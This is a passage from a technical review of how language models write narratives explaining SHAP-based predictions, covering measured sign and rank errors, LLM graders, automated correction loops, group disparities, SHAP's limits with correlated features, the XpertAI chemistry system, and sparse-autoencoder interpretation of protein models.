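The most recent figures come from Van den Bulck and colleagues, who had five language models each explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. A language model from a different company did the extraction. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
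|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These rates are per feature, and each narrative had three main features. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sign error rate of 1.4% therefore means that between 1.4% and about 4% of its narratives contained a reversed sign, depending on how many errors fell in the same narrative. For GPT-4.1, the range is about 6% to 17%. Rank accuracy looks worse partly because swapping two features counts as two errors. People make these mistakes too. The narratives that people wrote for *How good is my story?*, on partly different data, scored about 97% on sign and 94% to 97% on rank.

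The small models did much worse. GPT-4o mini copied values nearly as well as the large models but got more than a quarter of the signs wrong; random guessing would get half wrong. A laboratory that runs a small model on its own computers to keep unpublished molecules private should therefore check signs especially carefully.

### Attributions that contradict common sense

Sign errors tend to make a narrative more plausible. In one experiment, *How good is my story?* reversed the signs and the order of the top features before giving the table to the language model. A faithful narrative would have repeated absurd claims, such as that scoring goals lowers a football team's chance of having the man of the match. Instead, four language models restored 15% to 31% of the signs to their original direction. With unaltered tables, they got at most about 4% wrong. The changes were corrections only because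 the researchers had falsified the table, and the same tendency introduces errors when the table is real.

In a case that He and Martens found with a real table, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, according to the SHAP values, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In their data, 86% of sign errors presented a feature that had favoured the applicant as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models misrepresented more than half of the favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

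Some of this probably comes from the task, since every narrative had to explain an unfavourable decision. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing, so none of them could explain the decision. Two of the models then wrote narratives that presented strengths as risks and said that students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past.

Smoothing over surprising attributions matters more to a scientist than the average error rate suggests, because it hides results that could reveal a badly trained model or a real finding. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend including counterintuitive feature values when evaluating narratives. Measuring average accuracy on ordinary cases does not replace this test.

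### Asking a language model for a grade

Explingo's GRADER gives GPT-4o the SHAP explanation and the narrative and has it grade the narrative. A narrative can pass on accuracy without mentioning every feature. Completeness has three levels, with full marks for including every feature, value and direction. A formula scores conciseness from the number of words per feature. GPT-4o grades each narrative five times, and GRADER averages the scores.

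Zytek and colleagues labelled 50 narratives for accuracy by hand, and GRADER's grades matched 48 of the labels. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and failed one of the 34 accurate ones. However, the team had adjusted the prompt until agreement on these 50 examples reached at least 95%, so agreement on new narratives could be lower. With early versions of the prompt, GRADER often missed a wrong direction when the values were correct, so the team had to add an instruction about it.

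GRADER can also act as a safeguard. If a narrative scores too low, the system shows the user a plot instead. This requires reliable grades, but the grades were unreliable on one set of narratives about mushrooms. The SHAP values for one mushroom showed that its lack of odour and its broad gills both made "poisonous" more likely. The narrative reported this correctly, but GRADER gave it a failing grade. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training makes GPT-4o cautious about poisonous mushrooms. Alternatively, the grader may, like the writers described above, be biased against attributions that conflict with its prior assumptions. Extraction is less prone to this problem because the language model only reads the text and a program makes the comparison. It also shows which feature the narrative describes incorrectly, so the error can be addressed.

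### Checking and rewriting in a loop

He and Martens used extraction to correct narratives automatically. One language model call writes the narrative, another extracts rank, sign and value from it, and a program lists the mismatches. The writer revises the text, and the process repeats until the narrative passes or has been rewritten twice. They started with 100 narratives about students, football matches, credit, diabetes and stroke, having chosen the worst of four batches. About 30 of the 100 contained an error.

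They compared several kinds of feedback. The simplest names only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong sign. A second adds the correction. A third also includes suggestions from a "coherence agent", which assesses only how well the text flows. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still failed the check after two rewrites.

| Language model | Errors named | Corrections added | Coherence advice added |
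|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

The best result was a drop from 30 faulty narratives to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could find the right answer in the original prompt when told where the error was, while the other three models had to be given the correction. Advice from the coherence agent undid most of the gains and sometimes made things worse. For example, it would suggest grouping all the positive factors together, which reads better but puts the factors out of rank order. A narrative that has been edited for style therefore needs to be checked again.

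Many of the remaining failures were false alarms. If a narrative calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", a reader can't tell which is larger, and the extractor may guess wrong. Claude often solved this by adding phrases such as "the second most impactful factor". He and Martens also had all five language models extract the information and vote. Voting cut Claude's failures from 3 to 1, but it worsened DeepSeek's results in most designs, apparently because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. Allowing up to nine rewrites did little more to improve most models' results.

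Missed errors are a bigger worry than false alarms because the loop stops as soon as a narrative passes. If the extractor overlooks an error, the error stays in the text and the narrative counts as a success. He and Martens assumed that such misses are rare, citing the earlier test in which extraction caught all 60 shuffled narratives. They did not measure how often the extractor misses single, subtle errors.

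Longer explanations were also harder to correct. When explanations covered eight features instead of four, GPT-5's rank accuracy after rewriting fell from 97% to 83%, although DeepSeek's fell only from 98% to 97%. Models of molecules often use dozens or hundreds of features, so a chemist who wants an explanation to cover more of them can expect more errors in how it ranks them.

### Do errors fall evenly?

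An average can hide errors that cluster on particular cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such clusters among social groups by generating narratives with each applicant's protected attributes (such as sex, age or race) disclosed, withheld, or swapped for another value. If swapping an attribute changes the narrative, the attribute caused the change. Differences between groups that remain when the attribute is withheld come from the applicants' other features.

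After correction for the large number of comparisons, 19 differences in faithfulness remained, along with 34 in which features the narratives mentioned and 6 in tone. The faithfulness differences came from feature values. In the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, the narratives gave the correct sign for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. There was a similar gap between age groups, and relabelling young employees as older barely changed the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no faithfulness differences.

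Differences in content and tone mostly came from the label itself, and they appeared in the best models' narratives too. In 38% of narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. Narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively about boys than about girls, and relabelling a girl as a boy removed the difference. The study measured tone by counting positive and negative words, and did not test whether readers noticed or minded.

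Withholding the labels removed most of the differences in content and tone but not the factual errors. In one set of cases, GPT-4o mini invented feature values more often without the labels.

Molecules have no protected attributes, but the mechanism behind the faithfulness differences could apply to them. Chemists usually work on a series of related compounds that share a core structure. If a language model always reverses the sign of one surprising feature that every compound in the series has, every narrative will contain the same error, and the repetition might look like confirmation. A check on a random sample of molecules could miss this, so it would make sense to report accuracy separately for each feature and each chemical series.

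### Where SHAP values can mislead

All of these checks treat the SHAP table as the truth, but correlated features can make the table itself misleading. Consider a linear model with two features,

$$f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the number of rings and the molecular weight, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the features are independent, each SHAP value depends only on how far that feature is from its own average, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, so $\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1$. Now suppose that the features are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, and that SHAP uses the observational method, in which a known feature changes what one expects of an unknown one. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

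$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

Suppose the model does not use weight, with $\beta_1 = -1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 and a molecule is one standard deviation above average on both, the SHAP values are −0.6 for rings and −0.4 for weight. A narrative with the claim that weight lowered the prediction by 0.4 would pass extraction and GRADER, even though changing the weight alone would not change the prediction.

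The interventional method avoids this error by breaking the link between the features, but it can then give the model impossible inputs. *RelShap* (2026) describes how the default version of Kernel SHAP, a widely used implementation, fills in each missing feature with values from the training data regardless of the known features. The program might therefore combine three aromatic rings with a molecular weight of 80, which is about that of a single benzene ring. No such molecule exists, so the model never learned what to predict for one. The model's arbitrary output is still included in the average that becomes the SHAP value.

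SHAP also sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out. A narrative would then describe rings and weight as opposing influences, even though they tend to rise together in real molecules. The paper recommends examining correlations alongside SHAP values. Including the correlations in the prompt would at least let a narrative describe such features as a group.

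The background data, the sample that supplies values for missing features, also affects the result. An earlier example showed that a different reference set could turn a below-average prediction into an above-average one. Even different samples from the same data can produce different explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same input with different samples of 100 background cases. In one credit example, the top three features in one run were the amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model's confidence in its prediction was high both times.

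Two SHAP runs could produce fluent narratives that each match their own table but have no main reason in common. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single SHAP run as one draw from a distribution. A cautious system could run SHAP several times and describe only the features that stay near the top. Larger background samples also help, but they take more computing time. Replacing the sample with a few cluster averages makes the results more consistent across runs, but the values may be far from those that the full data would give.

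This instability affects versions of SHAP that rely on sampling. Van den Bulck and colleagues, like He and Martens, used a version for decision trees that can calculate SHAP values without sampling combinations of features. Their tables should be more repeatable than those for a neural network, but they still depend on the choices made about correlated features and reference data.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct SHAP value. They may take "The hydroxyl group raises the prediction by 0.6" to mean that removing the group would lower the prediction by 0.6. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that changing one feature can change the SHAP values of all the others. Readers can safely interpret the value this way only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature.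 For any other model, the chemist should remove the group and rerun the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

Rerunning the model allows a test that does not depend on SHAP. Someone who reads a good description of a model should be able to predict what the model will do in new situations. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built such a test around Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained one model to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters.

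In each of 41 scenarios, a system answers a question about a game-playing model's behaviour, such as why it made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model acting as evaluator reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction describes a change to the game and the action that the explanation implies the model would then take. The researchers make each change, run the game-playing model, and count how many predictions match what it does.

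Kim and colleagues also used the idea to improve explanations. Their system, FAX, drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It tests each doubtful claim up to three times by altering the game and running the model. FAX keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those the tests don't settle.

| Source of the explanation | Predictions that came true | Fluency (0 to 1) |
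|---|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no claim testing | 17% | 0.99 |
| Same, plus a general review of its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Turning the tools' output into good prose did not make it more useful for predicting the model's behavior. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, so the gain came from testing claims. The system processed about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) per question with claim testing and 15,000 without it.

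Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. The score is hard to interpret on its own because each explanation generates its own tests, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that covers a broad strategy. The comparison lacked a system that ran the game-playing model equally often without aiming at specific claims, so some of the benefit may come from the extra information those runs provide. No people took part, and the same language model wrote and evaluated the explanations. A smaller evaluator from the same family gave lower scores but still ranked FAX first.

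The test is also less informative on familiar subjects. On standard data about diabetes, reoffending and credit, where guessing would score 0.50, a language model without any explanation tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could often infer from general knowledge how the prediction model would behave. Kim and colleagues then removed each prediction model's most important feature and retrained it, so that general knowledge would mislead. FAX scored 0.71, while the unaided language model fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables or 0.68 according to its text.

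Solubility is a familiar subject in this sense, since a language model has already learned that hydroxyl groups usually increase it and large flat ring systems usually reduce it. A fair test for the chemist would focus on cases where her model departs from textbook expectations. She could ask a colleague to read the narrative and predict how the output will change for ten altered molecules, then run the model on them. But it is rarely possible to change only one feature of a real molecule. Removing the hydroxyl group also lowers the weight by 16, so either change could affect the prediction. Kim and colleagues would mark a test that changes several factors at once as inconclusive. Editing only the weight in the model's input would separate the two effects, but the input would then describe a molecule that cannot exist.

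## Where do the scientific reasons in a narrative come from?

An attribution shows that a feature mattered to the model, not why it matters in nature, so a reason such as the tight stacking of aromatic rings in a crystal has to come from somewhere else. It can come from published papers that software retrieves, from what the language model learned in training, or from the prediction model's own internals. (TxGNN, a model that suggests new uses for drugs, instead shows paths through a database of known biological relations.)

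### Papers that the system retrieves

The best-documented system of this kind in chemistry is XpertAI, which Wellawatte and Schwaller (2025) describe in *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning*. It works in five steps:

1. The user uploads a table of molecules or materials, with features a chemist can read and a measured property.
2. XpertAI trains a model made of many small decision trees on the table.
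3. It computes SHAP values and averages them over the data set to find the features that matter most overall.
4. It searches a collection of papers for passages about those features and the property, avoiding passages that repeat each other.
5. GPT-4o receives the passages, along with worked examples of good reasoning, and writes an explanation with citations.

The tree model is called a surrogate, but it learns from the measurements rather than from another model's outputs, so by default XpertAI explains its own model. A chemist who already has a solubility model would need to connect it through the code. Because of the averaging, the explanation also covers solubility in general rather than why one molecule received a prediction of −3.8.

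Wellawatte and Schwaller tried XpertAI on five properties. Two concern metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal nodes joined by organic linkers. These are the presence of open metal sites, where a metal atom has room to bind something else, and the pore-limiting diameter, which is the width of the narrowest passage through the pores. Another property is the upper flammability limit, the highest concentration of a vapour in air that will still burn. The researchers chose the papers by hand and later checked the citations.

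| Property | Size of data set | Papers supplied | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open metal sites | 3,734 | 41 | 2 of 3 |
| Pore-limiting diameter | 3,734 | 24 | 1 of 2 |
| Toxicity | 1,478 | 45 | 1 of 1 |
| Solubility | 9,982 | 27 | 2 of 2 |
| Upper flammability limit | 79 | 15 | 2 of 2 |

Eight of the ten citations were accurate, which is a decent result, though the sample is very small. Both inaccurate citations were to the paper that describes the database of frameworks.

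A correct citation shows that someone has published a claim, but not that the claim explains why the model relies on a feature, and papers can often supply a reason for an effect in either direction. This happened in XpertAI's own solubility case. In the preprint, Wellawatte and Schwaller (2023), *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using XAI*, two of the top features were a pair of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) bonded to each other, and an atom with three heteroatom neighbours. XpertAI's text explained that both can increase solubility because they make a molecule more polar, and it cited a paper for each. The journal version used the same number of molecules from the same database and found the same features, but its text reported that both have strong negative correlations with solubility and gave reasons involving planarity,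 symmetry and hydrogen bonding, again with citations.

The two texts cannot both describe the data correctly. One possible cause is that software commonly averages the absolute sizes of SHAP values, which ranks the features but discards their signs. A language model that receives only a ranking has to get the direction of each feature's effect from somewhere else, and "polar groups help molecules dissolve" is an obvious guess.

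### When the papers contain no link

The most useful sentence in XpertAI's output may be one that reports a gap in its sources. "Symmetry function G1" was one of the top features for pore-limiting diameter. XpertAI's text suggested that this feature might affect the arrangement of the atoms and so the size of the pores, but added that "an explicit relationship" between the two "was not found in the given documents". The researchers had instructed the system to report such gaps, and they present the passage as a sign of scientific rigour.

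The journal text is better than the preprint, which described the feature as a measure of the framework's symmetry and cited a paper for the idea that symmetrical frameworks have more uniform pores. But the journal text adds that the documents discuss geometry, which is "inherently related to symmetry", and gives a citation for that. A hurried reader could still take this as support. The link to symmetry may also rest on a misunderstanding. In materials modelling, symmetry functions usually describe how an atom's neighbours are arranged. They are named for the fact that their values stay the same when the structure is rotated, not for measuring how symmetrical it is. If G1 is one of these functions, the language model inferred a mechanism from the feature's name.

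Wellawatte and Schwaller identify feature names as a main cause of failure. Few papers contain a phrase like "presence of an atom with three heteroatom neighbors", so the system searches for something similar, and the explanation can differ from the SHAP results. A chemist who wants retrieval to work should therefore choose features that other chemists write about.

The flammability case shows that a narrative can combine accurate references with an unsupported mechanism. The model was weak, with a high test error and a data set of 79 compounds, 63 of them for training. The journal version presents the case as a deliberate negative example and warns that the model may have learned spurious relationships. XpertAI still produced a fluent account of how molecular symmetry and dipole moment (the separation of charge within a molecule) influence flammability. Both of its citations were accurate,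 but the researchers found that the cited papers did not explicitly link any of the features to the flammability limit.

In the preprint, the same data set appeared as an ordinary case. The text confidently stated a mechanism for every feature, for example that polar molecules disperse less well in air and so are less likely to burn. Its only citation for these mechanisms was the modelling study that had supplied the data and the features. Using a feature to predict flammability does not show how the feature affects it, and a reader who saw only the citation would probably miss the difference.

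### How chemists scored XpertAI

For the journal version, five graduate students in chemistry scored explanations from XpertAI, from ChatGPT alone and from SHAP plots. They rated each explanation out of 6 for accuracy, interpretability, accessibility, usefulness in research and specificity to the data. XpertAI scored well on average in every category. In the first four cases it did at least as well as ChatGPT on interpretability, accessibility and usefulness. In the flammability case it scored lower than ChatGPT on everything except specificity, so the chemists did notice something was wrong.

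In the preprint, three chemists rated ChatGPT's explanations as more accurate than XpertAI's. Wellawatte and Schwaller argued that experts are good at validating general scientific statements, whereas XpertAI makes claims about a particular data set. That is plausible, but it also means that safe generalities tend to get high scores for this kind of accuracy. ChatGPT never saw the data, and its remark that hydroxyl groups help molecules dissolve is true but doesn't explain what any model learned. The researchers changed the language model, the supplied papers, the scoring categories and the number of chemists between the two versions, so the improvement has no single clear cause.

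The five students are closer to the intended readers than the lay people in most studies of narratives, but they were grading explanations and did not have to decide whether to believe a prediction. The texts were also easy to tell apart, since only XpertAI's discussed the data set's own features.

The researchers also asked Claude to compare the explanations without telling it which method had produced each one. Claude preferred XpertAI's in four of the five cases, partly because it thought the many references established accuracy. It did not check whether the references supported the claims, and a human reader might not either.

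Another measure in the journal version, called precision, is easy to misread. The researchers ran each system five times and recorded whether each text described a feature's effect as positive, negative or unclear. They then computed

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{features}} \times N_{\text{runs}}} \sum_i \left| n_{i,\text{positive}} - n_{i,\text{negative}} \right|$$

where $n_{i,\text{positive}}$ is the number of runs that gave feature $i$ a positive effect. If four runs are positive and one is negative, the feature scores 3/5, or 0.6. A system that gives the wrong direction all five times scores a perfect 1. The measure is therefore one of consistency, and the solubility reversal between the two versions shows why consistency within one set of runs is not enough.

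Small language models were poor at citing. The researchers gave five open models the same features and papers, and the best scored 1.8 out of 5 for its references. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters sometimes labelled its citations as hypothetical. Newer models are probably better, but a laboratory that runs a small model locally should check the references as well as the signs.

### What the language model already knows

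An explanation written with retrieval can still draw on what the language model learned in training. To test XpertAI fairly, Wellawatte and Schwaller left a review of open metal sites out of the supplied papers, then reported that the explanation agreed with the review. But the review dates from 2019 and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the model may have already learned the review's conclusions.

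Many systems rely on this knowledge alone. In a solubility example that Wellawatte and colleagues review, the generated text attributes the effect of a carboxylic acid group to its polarity and its ability to form hydrogen bonds with water. This is standard chemistry that a chemist hardly needs a language model to provide. Explaining a property that chemists do not understand well would be a harder test.

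Sturm, Teufel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI*, which they later revised to include GPT-4o. Some small molecules clump together in water and interfere with proteins, so they look like promising drugs in screening tests when they are not. Chemists disagree about what makes a molecule do this. The researchers trained a graph neural network, a model that treats atoms as nodes and bonds as links, on about 189,000 molecules. The model marks which parts of each molecule count as evidence for or against aggregation. The researchers then grouped similar marked parts into 159 recurring structural motifs.

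The team then gave GPT-4o a motif, told it whether the motif was linked to aggregation, and asked for a mechanism. The answers mentioned hydrogen bonding, the stacking of flat rings, and bulky groups that prevent stacking. The researchers called these effects "true but not novel".

This could happen because GPT-4o was repeating textbook statements about aggregation. To check, the researchers gave it all the motifs again but replaced the name of the property with a placeholder. The answers largely matched the earlier ones, so the word "aggregation" was not the only source. Still, hydrogen bonding, stacking and bulk are among the first things a chemist would mention when comparing almost any two groups of organic fragments. A stronger test would be to swap the two groups, or fill them with random motifs, and see whether GPT-4o produced an equally convincing mechanism.

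One answer did give the researchers a new idea. GPT-4o suggested that electron-donating groups make a ring richer in electrons, so that the ring interacts more with water and stacks less, which should reduce aggregation. But in a related test, GPT-4o wrote a summary that lists both electron-donating groups and bulky groups as features that increase aggregation, although the earlier answers described bulky groups as preventing stacking. A chemist who saw only one of these statements would have little reason to doubt it.

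The paper's main text concludes that language models can provide insight into such data sets. But according to the supporting information, GPT-4o's links to physical chemistry were uninformative in most cases, and specific insights that might lead to real understanding were still lacking.

The study's most original finding came from the team's analysis of the motifs, not from GPT-4o. The graph model treated ureas as evidence for aggregation and thioureas, which have sulfur in place of the urea's oxygen, as evidence against it. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this. Yet thioureas are slightly more common among the aggregators (about 2.7%) than among the other molecules (about 2.4%), based on the counts in the supporting information. The model seems to respond to the thiourea's surroundings, since it treated a thiourea next to a carbonyl group as evidence for aggregation. The pattern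 could be real chemistry or an artefact of training. Retrieved papers would not help explain an unreported pattern, and a language model would very likely give a reason for it in either case.

To find out, someone has to calculate or measure, and Sturm and colleagues did some of both for other motifs. Quantum-chemical calculations on 12 small ring compounds showed that the predicted aggregators attract each other more strongly, with two hydrogen bonds per pair. They also tested clioquinol, a known aggregator, against a version in which a methyl group caps the hydroxyl group. The model predicted this change would stop the clumping, and light-scattering measurements at up to 100 micromolar matched the prediction. This result supports the prediction more than it supports any one mechanism, because the methyl group both removes a hydrogen bond donor and adds bulk.

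The model's errors also limit what anyone can learn from its motifs. It was 82% accurate on balanced test data, but it recognised only 15 of the 30 aggregators in a separate set of 58 drugs.

### Looking inside the prediction model

Papers and background knowledge concern the world, so they cannot show what the prediction model has learned. Studying the model's internals can. Most of this work uses protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences and which biologists then use to predict structure and function. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of one such model, ESM-2. At each layer it represents every amino acid in a protein as 320 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one biological idea. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 320 numbers $x$ as a sum of a few building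 blocks:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of 320 numbers, $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is at this amino acid, and $b$ is a constant. Each layer has 10,240 features, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at once. Up to 2,548 features in a layer closely matched a concept in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, compared with at most 46 of the original numbers.

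Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the features, so Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe other features. Claude wrote each description from details of about 40 proteins and the feature's peak activity in each. It then used the description to predict the feature's peak activity in new proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

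A chemist's narrative about crystal packing has never been put through a test like this, in which a wrong description leads to wrong predictions. But the test is easier than it looks, because it only requires predicting how active a feature gets anywhere in a protein, not at which amino acid, and Claude could see the protein's database entry. One feature in the study is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes, in a region hundreds of amino acids long. The description "active in tyrosine recombinases" would do very well on the test even though it leaves out the two positions, which a biologist would most want to know.

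Later work has tried to make the tests stricter. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, point out that descriptions written by language models depend on the existing literature. They instead tested whether the local shape of the protein's backbone, along with its amino acid composition, predicts the exact positions where a feature is active. In the fourth layer, these properties predicted the positions better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for database labels matched to positions. A prediction can beat chance and still be weak, since a typical feature is active at only about 1% of positions. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, checks whether a feature has a recognisable pattern before labelling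 it. The check asks a language model to spot the odd one out among four examples where the feature is active and one where it isn't. A language model then writes a label, which the researchers turn into a prediction that could fail.

Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence than observing when it is active, because it tests what the feature does. Simon and Zou found features that respond to the amino acid glycine at every third position, as in collagen. Increasing their activity at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect.

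Other descriptions have done less well under intervention, which shows that a description can match when a neuron is active and still be a poor guide to what the neuron does. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write several one-sentence descriptions of each neuron, and kept the one from which another model best predicted the neuron's activity. They then boosted neurons whose descriptions mentioned zinc fingers, a common protein structure. Of the 100 sequences this generated, one contained a fully correct zinc finger. Suppressing neurons labelled "low molecular weight" made the generated proteins heavier, as expected, but so did suppressing neurons labelled "high molecular weight".

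Even a well-tested description is about the model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. It found that 52% of the model's 82,525 active features matched at least one entry in five biological databases, but that the features contained little information about which genes control which others. A narrative would claim too much if it treated a match with a known pathway as evidence that the model understands the pathway.

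Internal features can still suggest biology that researchers can check. One of Simon and Zou's features was highly active in a protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for the Nudix motif, a short sequence, but another database confirmed that the motif was there. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) likewise use such features to generate hypotheses about mechanisms. Interpreting the features is not yet automatic, and in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, experts mostly had to work out by hand what each one meant.

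### Labelling each sentence by its source

The chemist deciding whether to make her molecule needs to know which of these sources each sentence comes from. Here is part of a narrative for the prediction of −3.8, with each sentence labelled by source. The label "model" includes the SHAP values, which have the limits already described.

| Sentence | Source | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The aromatic rings lowered the prediction by 0.9, more than any other feature. | Model | Compare it with the SHAP values. |
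| Sturm and colleagues found that molecules that aggregate in water have more aromatic rings on average. | Paper | Read the passage, and notice that it is about aggregation, not solubility. |
| The rings may make this molecule less soluble by packing tightly in its crystal. | Conjecture | Look up the melting points of close relatives, since tight packing tends to raise them. |
| The hydroxyl group raised the prediction by 0.6. | Model | Compare it with the SHAP values. |
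| The group may help by forming hydrogen bonds with water. | Conjecture | Compare relatives that have a free hydroxyl group with relatives in which a methyl group caps it. |

The labels require writers to separate claims that they would normally join in one sentence. For example, "The rings lowered the prediction by 0.9 because they pack tightly" combines a number from the model with a guess about crystals, which makes the guess sound measured. The sentence is also wrong about the model, which has no information about crystals. At most, tight packing could explain why molecules with more rings dissolved less well in the training data, a pattern the model then learned.

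The last sentence in the table is a conjecture, even though hydroxyl groups are known to form hydrogen bonds with water. In this molecule the group might instead bond to a neighbouring atom or hold the crystal together, and no one has checked. Labelling the sentence as conjecture does little harm, since the chemist can change the label when she finds a supporting measurement.

Letting the language model choose the labels would be unwise. The text in XpertAI's preprint cited a paper for every flammability mechanism, so the language model would presumably have labelled all of them as coming from a paper. A safer design would have ordinary software write the sentences about the model from the SHAP values, and allow the "paper" label only when the supporting passage is attached. Everything else would count as conjecture. Someone would still have to check that each passage supports its claim,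 as with research reports in general. A sentence about the model's internals would need experimental evidence, such as a test showing that switching off a feature that responds to flat rings raises the predicted solubility.

Labels matter most when the model has learned something odd, as in the earlier case where a badly trained model gave the hydroxyl group −0.6. With labels, the chemist would read that the group lowered the prediction, that none of the retrieved papers reports this effect in similar molecules, and that any reason the language model gives for it is a guess. She would then have good reason to test the model on a few molecules with known solubilities before spending two weeks on a new molecule.

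## Does questioning a model in conversation help?

A written narrative covers only the questions its designers expected, and the chemist may have others. She might wonder how much the prediction of −3.8 depends on the hydroxyl group, and ask, "What if this molecule had no hydroxyl group?" A conversational system connected to the prediction model can work out the answer in three steps:

1. Parse the question. A language model reads it along with the conversation so far and turns it into a command, such as "run the model on the current molecule with the number of hydroxyl groups set to zero".
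2. Run the operation. Ordinary software changes the input and runs the prediction model, which returns a new number, say −4.6.
3. Put the result into words, for example "Without the hydroxyl group, the model would predict −4.6 instead of −3.8."

A language model given only the earlier narrative can't do the second step. It would probably subtract the group's SHAP value of 0.6 and answer −4.4, although a SHAP value does not show what removing a feature would do.

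In a chat window, an answer that reports what shaped a model's output would look as good as one put together afterwards. Mathur and Desai (2026) raise this problem in an opinion piece, *Explanations as Dialogues*, with the example of a travel assistant that justifies a recommendation by citing the user's earlier remarks. The user can't tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant put the justification together afterwards.

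Answering from text alone can still be useful. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called EMCEE to discuss explanations of image classifiers. EMCEE worked from a description of the classifier and one example explanation, without rerunning the classifier. The 60 participants, who had never worked on explainable AI, tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers from their explanations. Among those who talked to EMCEE, accuracy on this task rose by 12 to 32 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. It barely changed among those who spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations instead. Each combination of group and explanation type had only five people.

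Many of the participants' questions were about concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and EMCEE could answer those from general knowledge. But some participants asked what would happen if part of the animal in the picture were hidden, and answering that required running the classifier again. Annotators judged 80% to 87% of a sample of EMCEE's answers factually correct. Participants' trust in the explanations also rose by about 0.7 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. However, the researchers had picked images for which the better classifiers gave more sensible explanations, so the study could not show whether people would also trust a sensible-looking explanation of a wrong prediction.

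### From TalkToModel to tool calling

In 2023, Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced TalkToModel, the best-known system that reruns the prediction model. It used a fine-tuned language model to translate each question into a custom grammar, then filled in templates with the results. The templates kept the answers close to the computed numbers, but the design was rigid. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers needed a new grammar and new training examples for each data set, and that the system could lose track of what "it" meant in a follow-up question. TalkToModel's best parsing accuracy was 76.8%.

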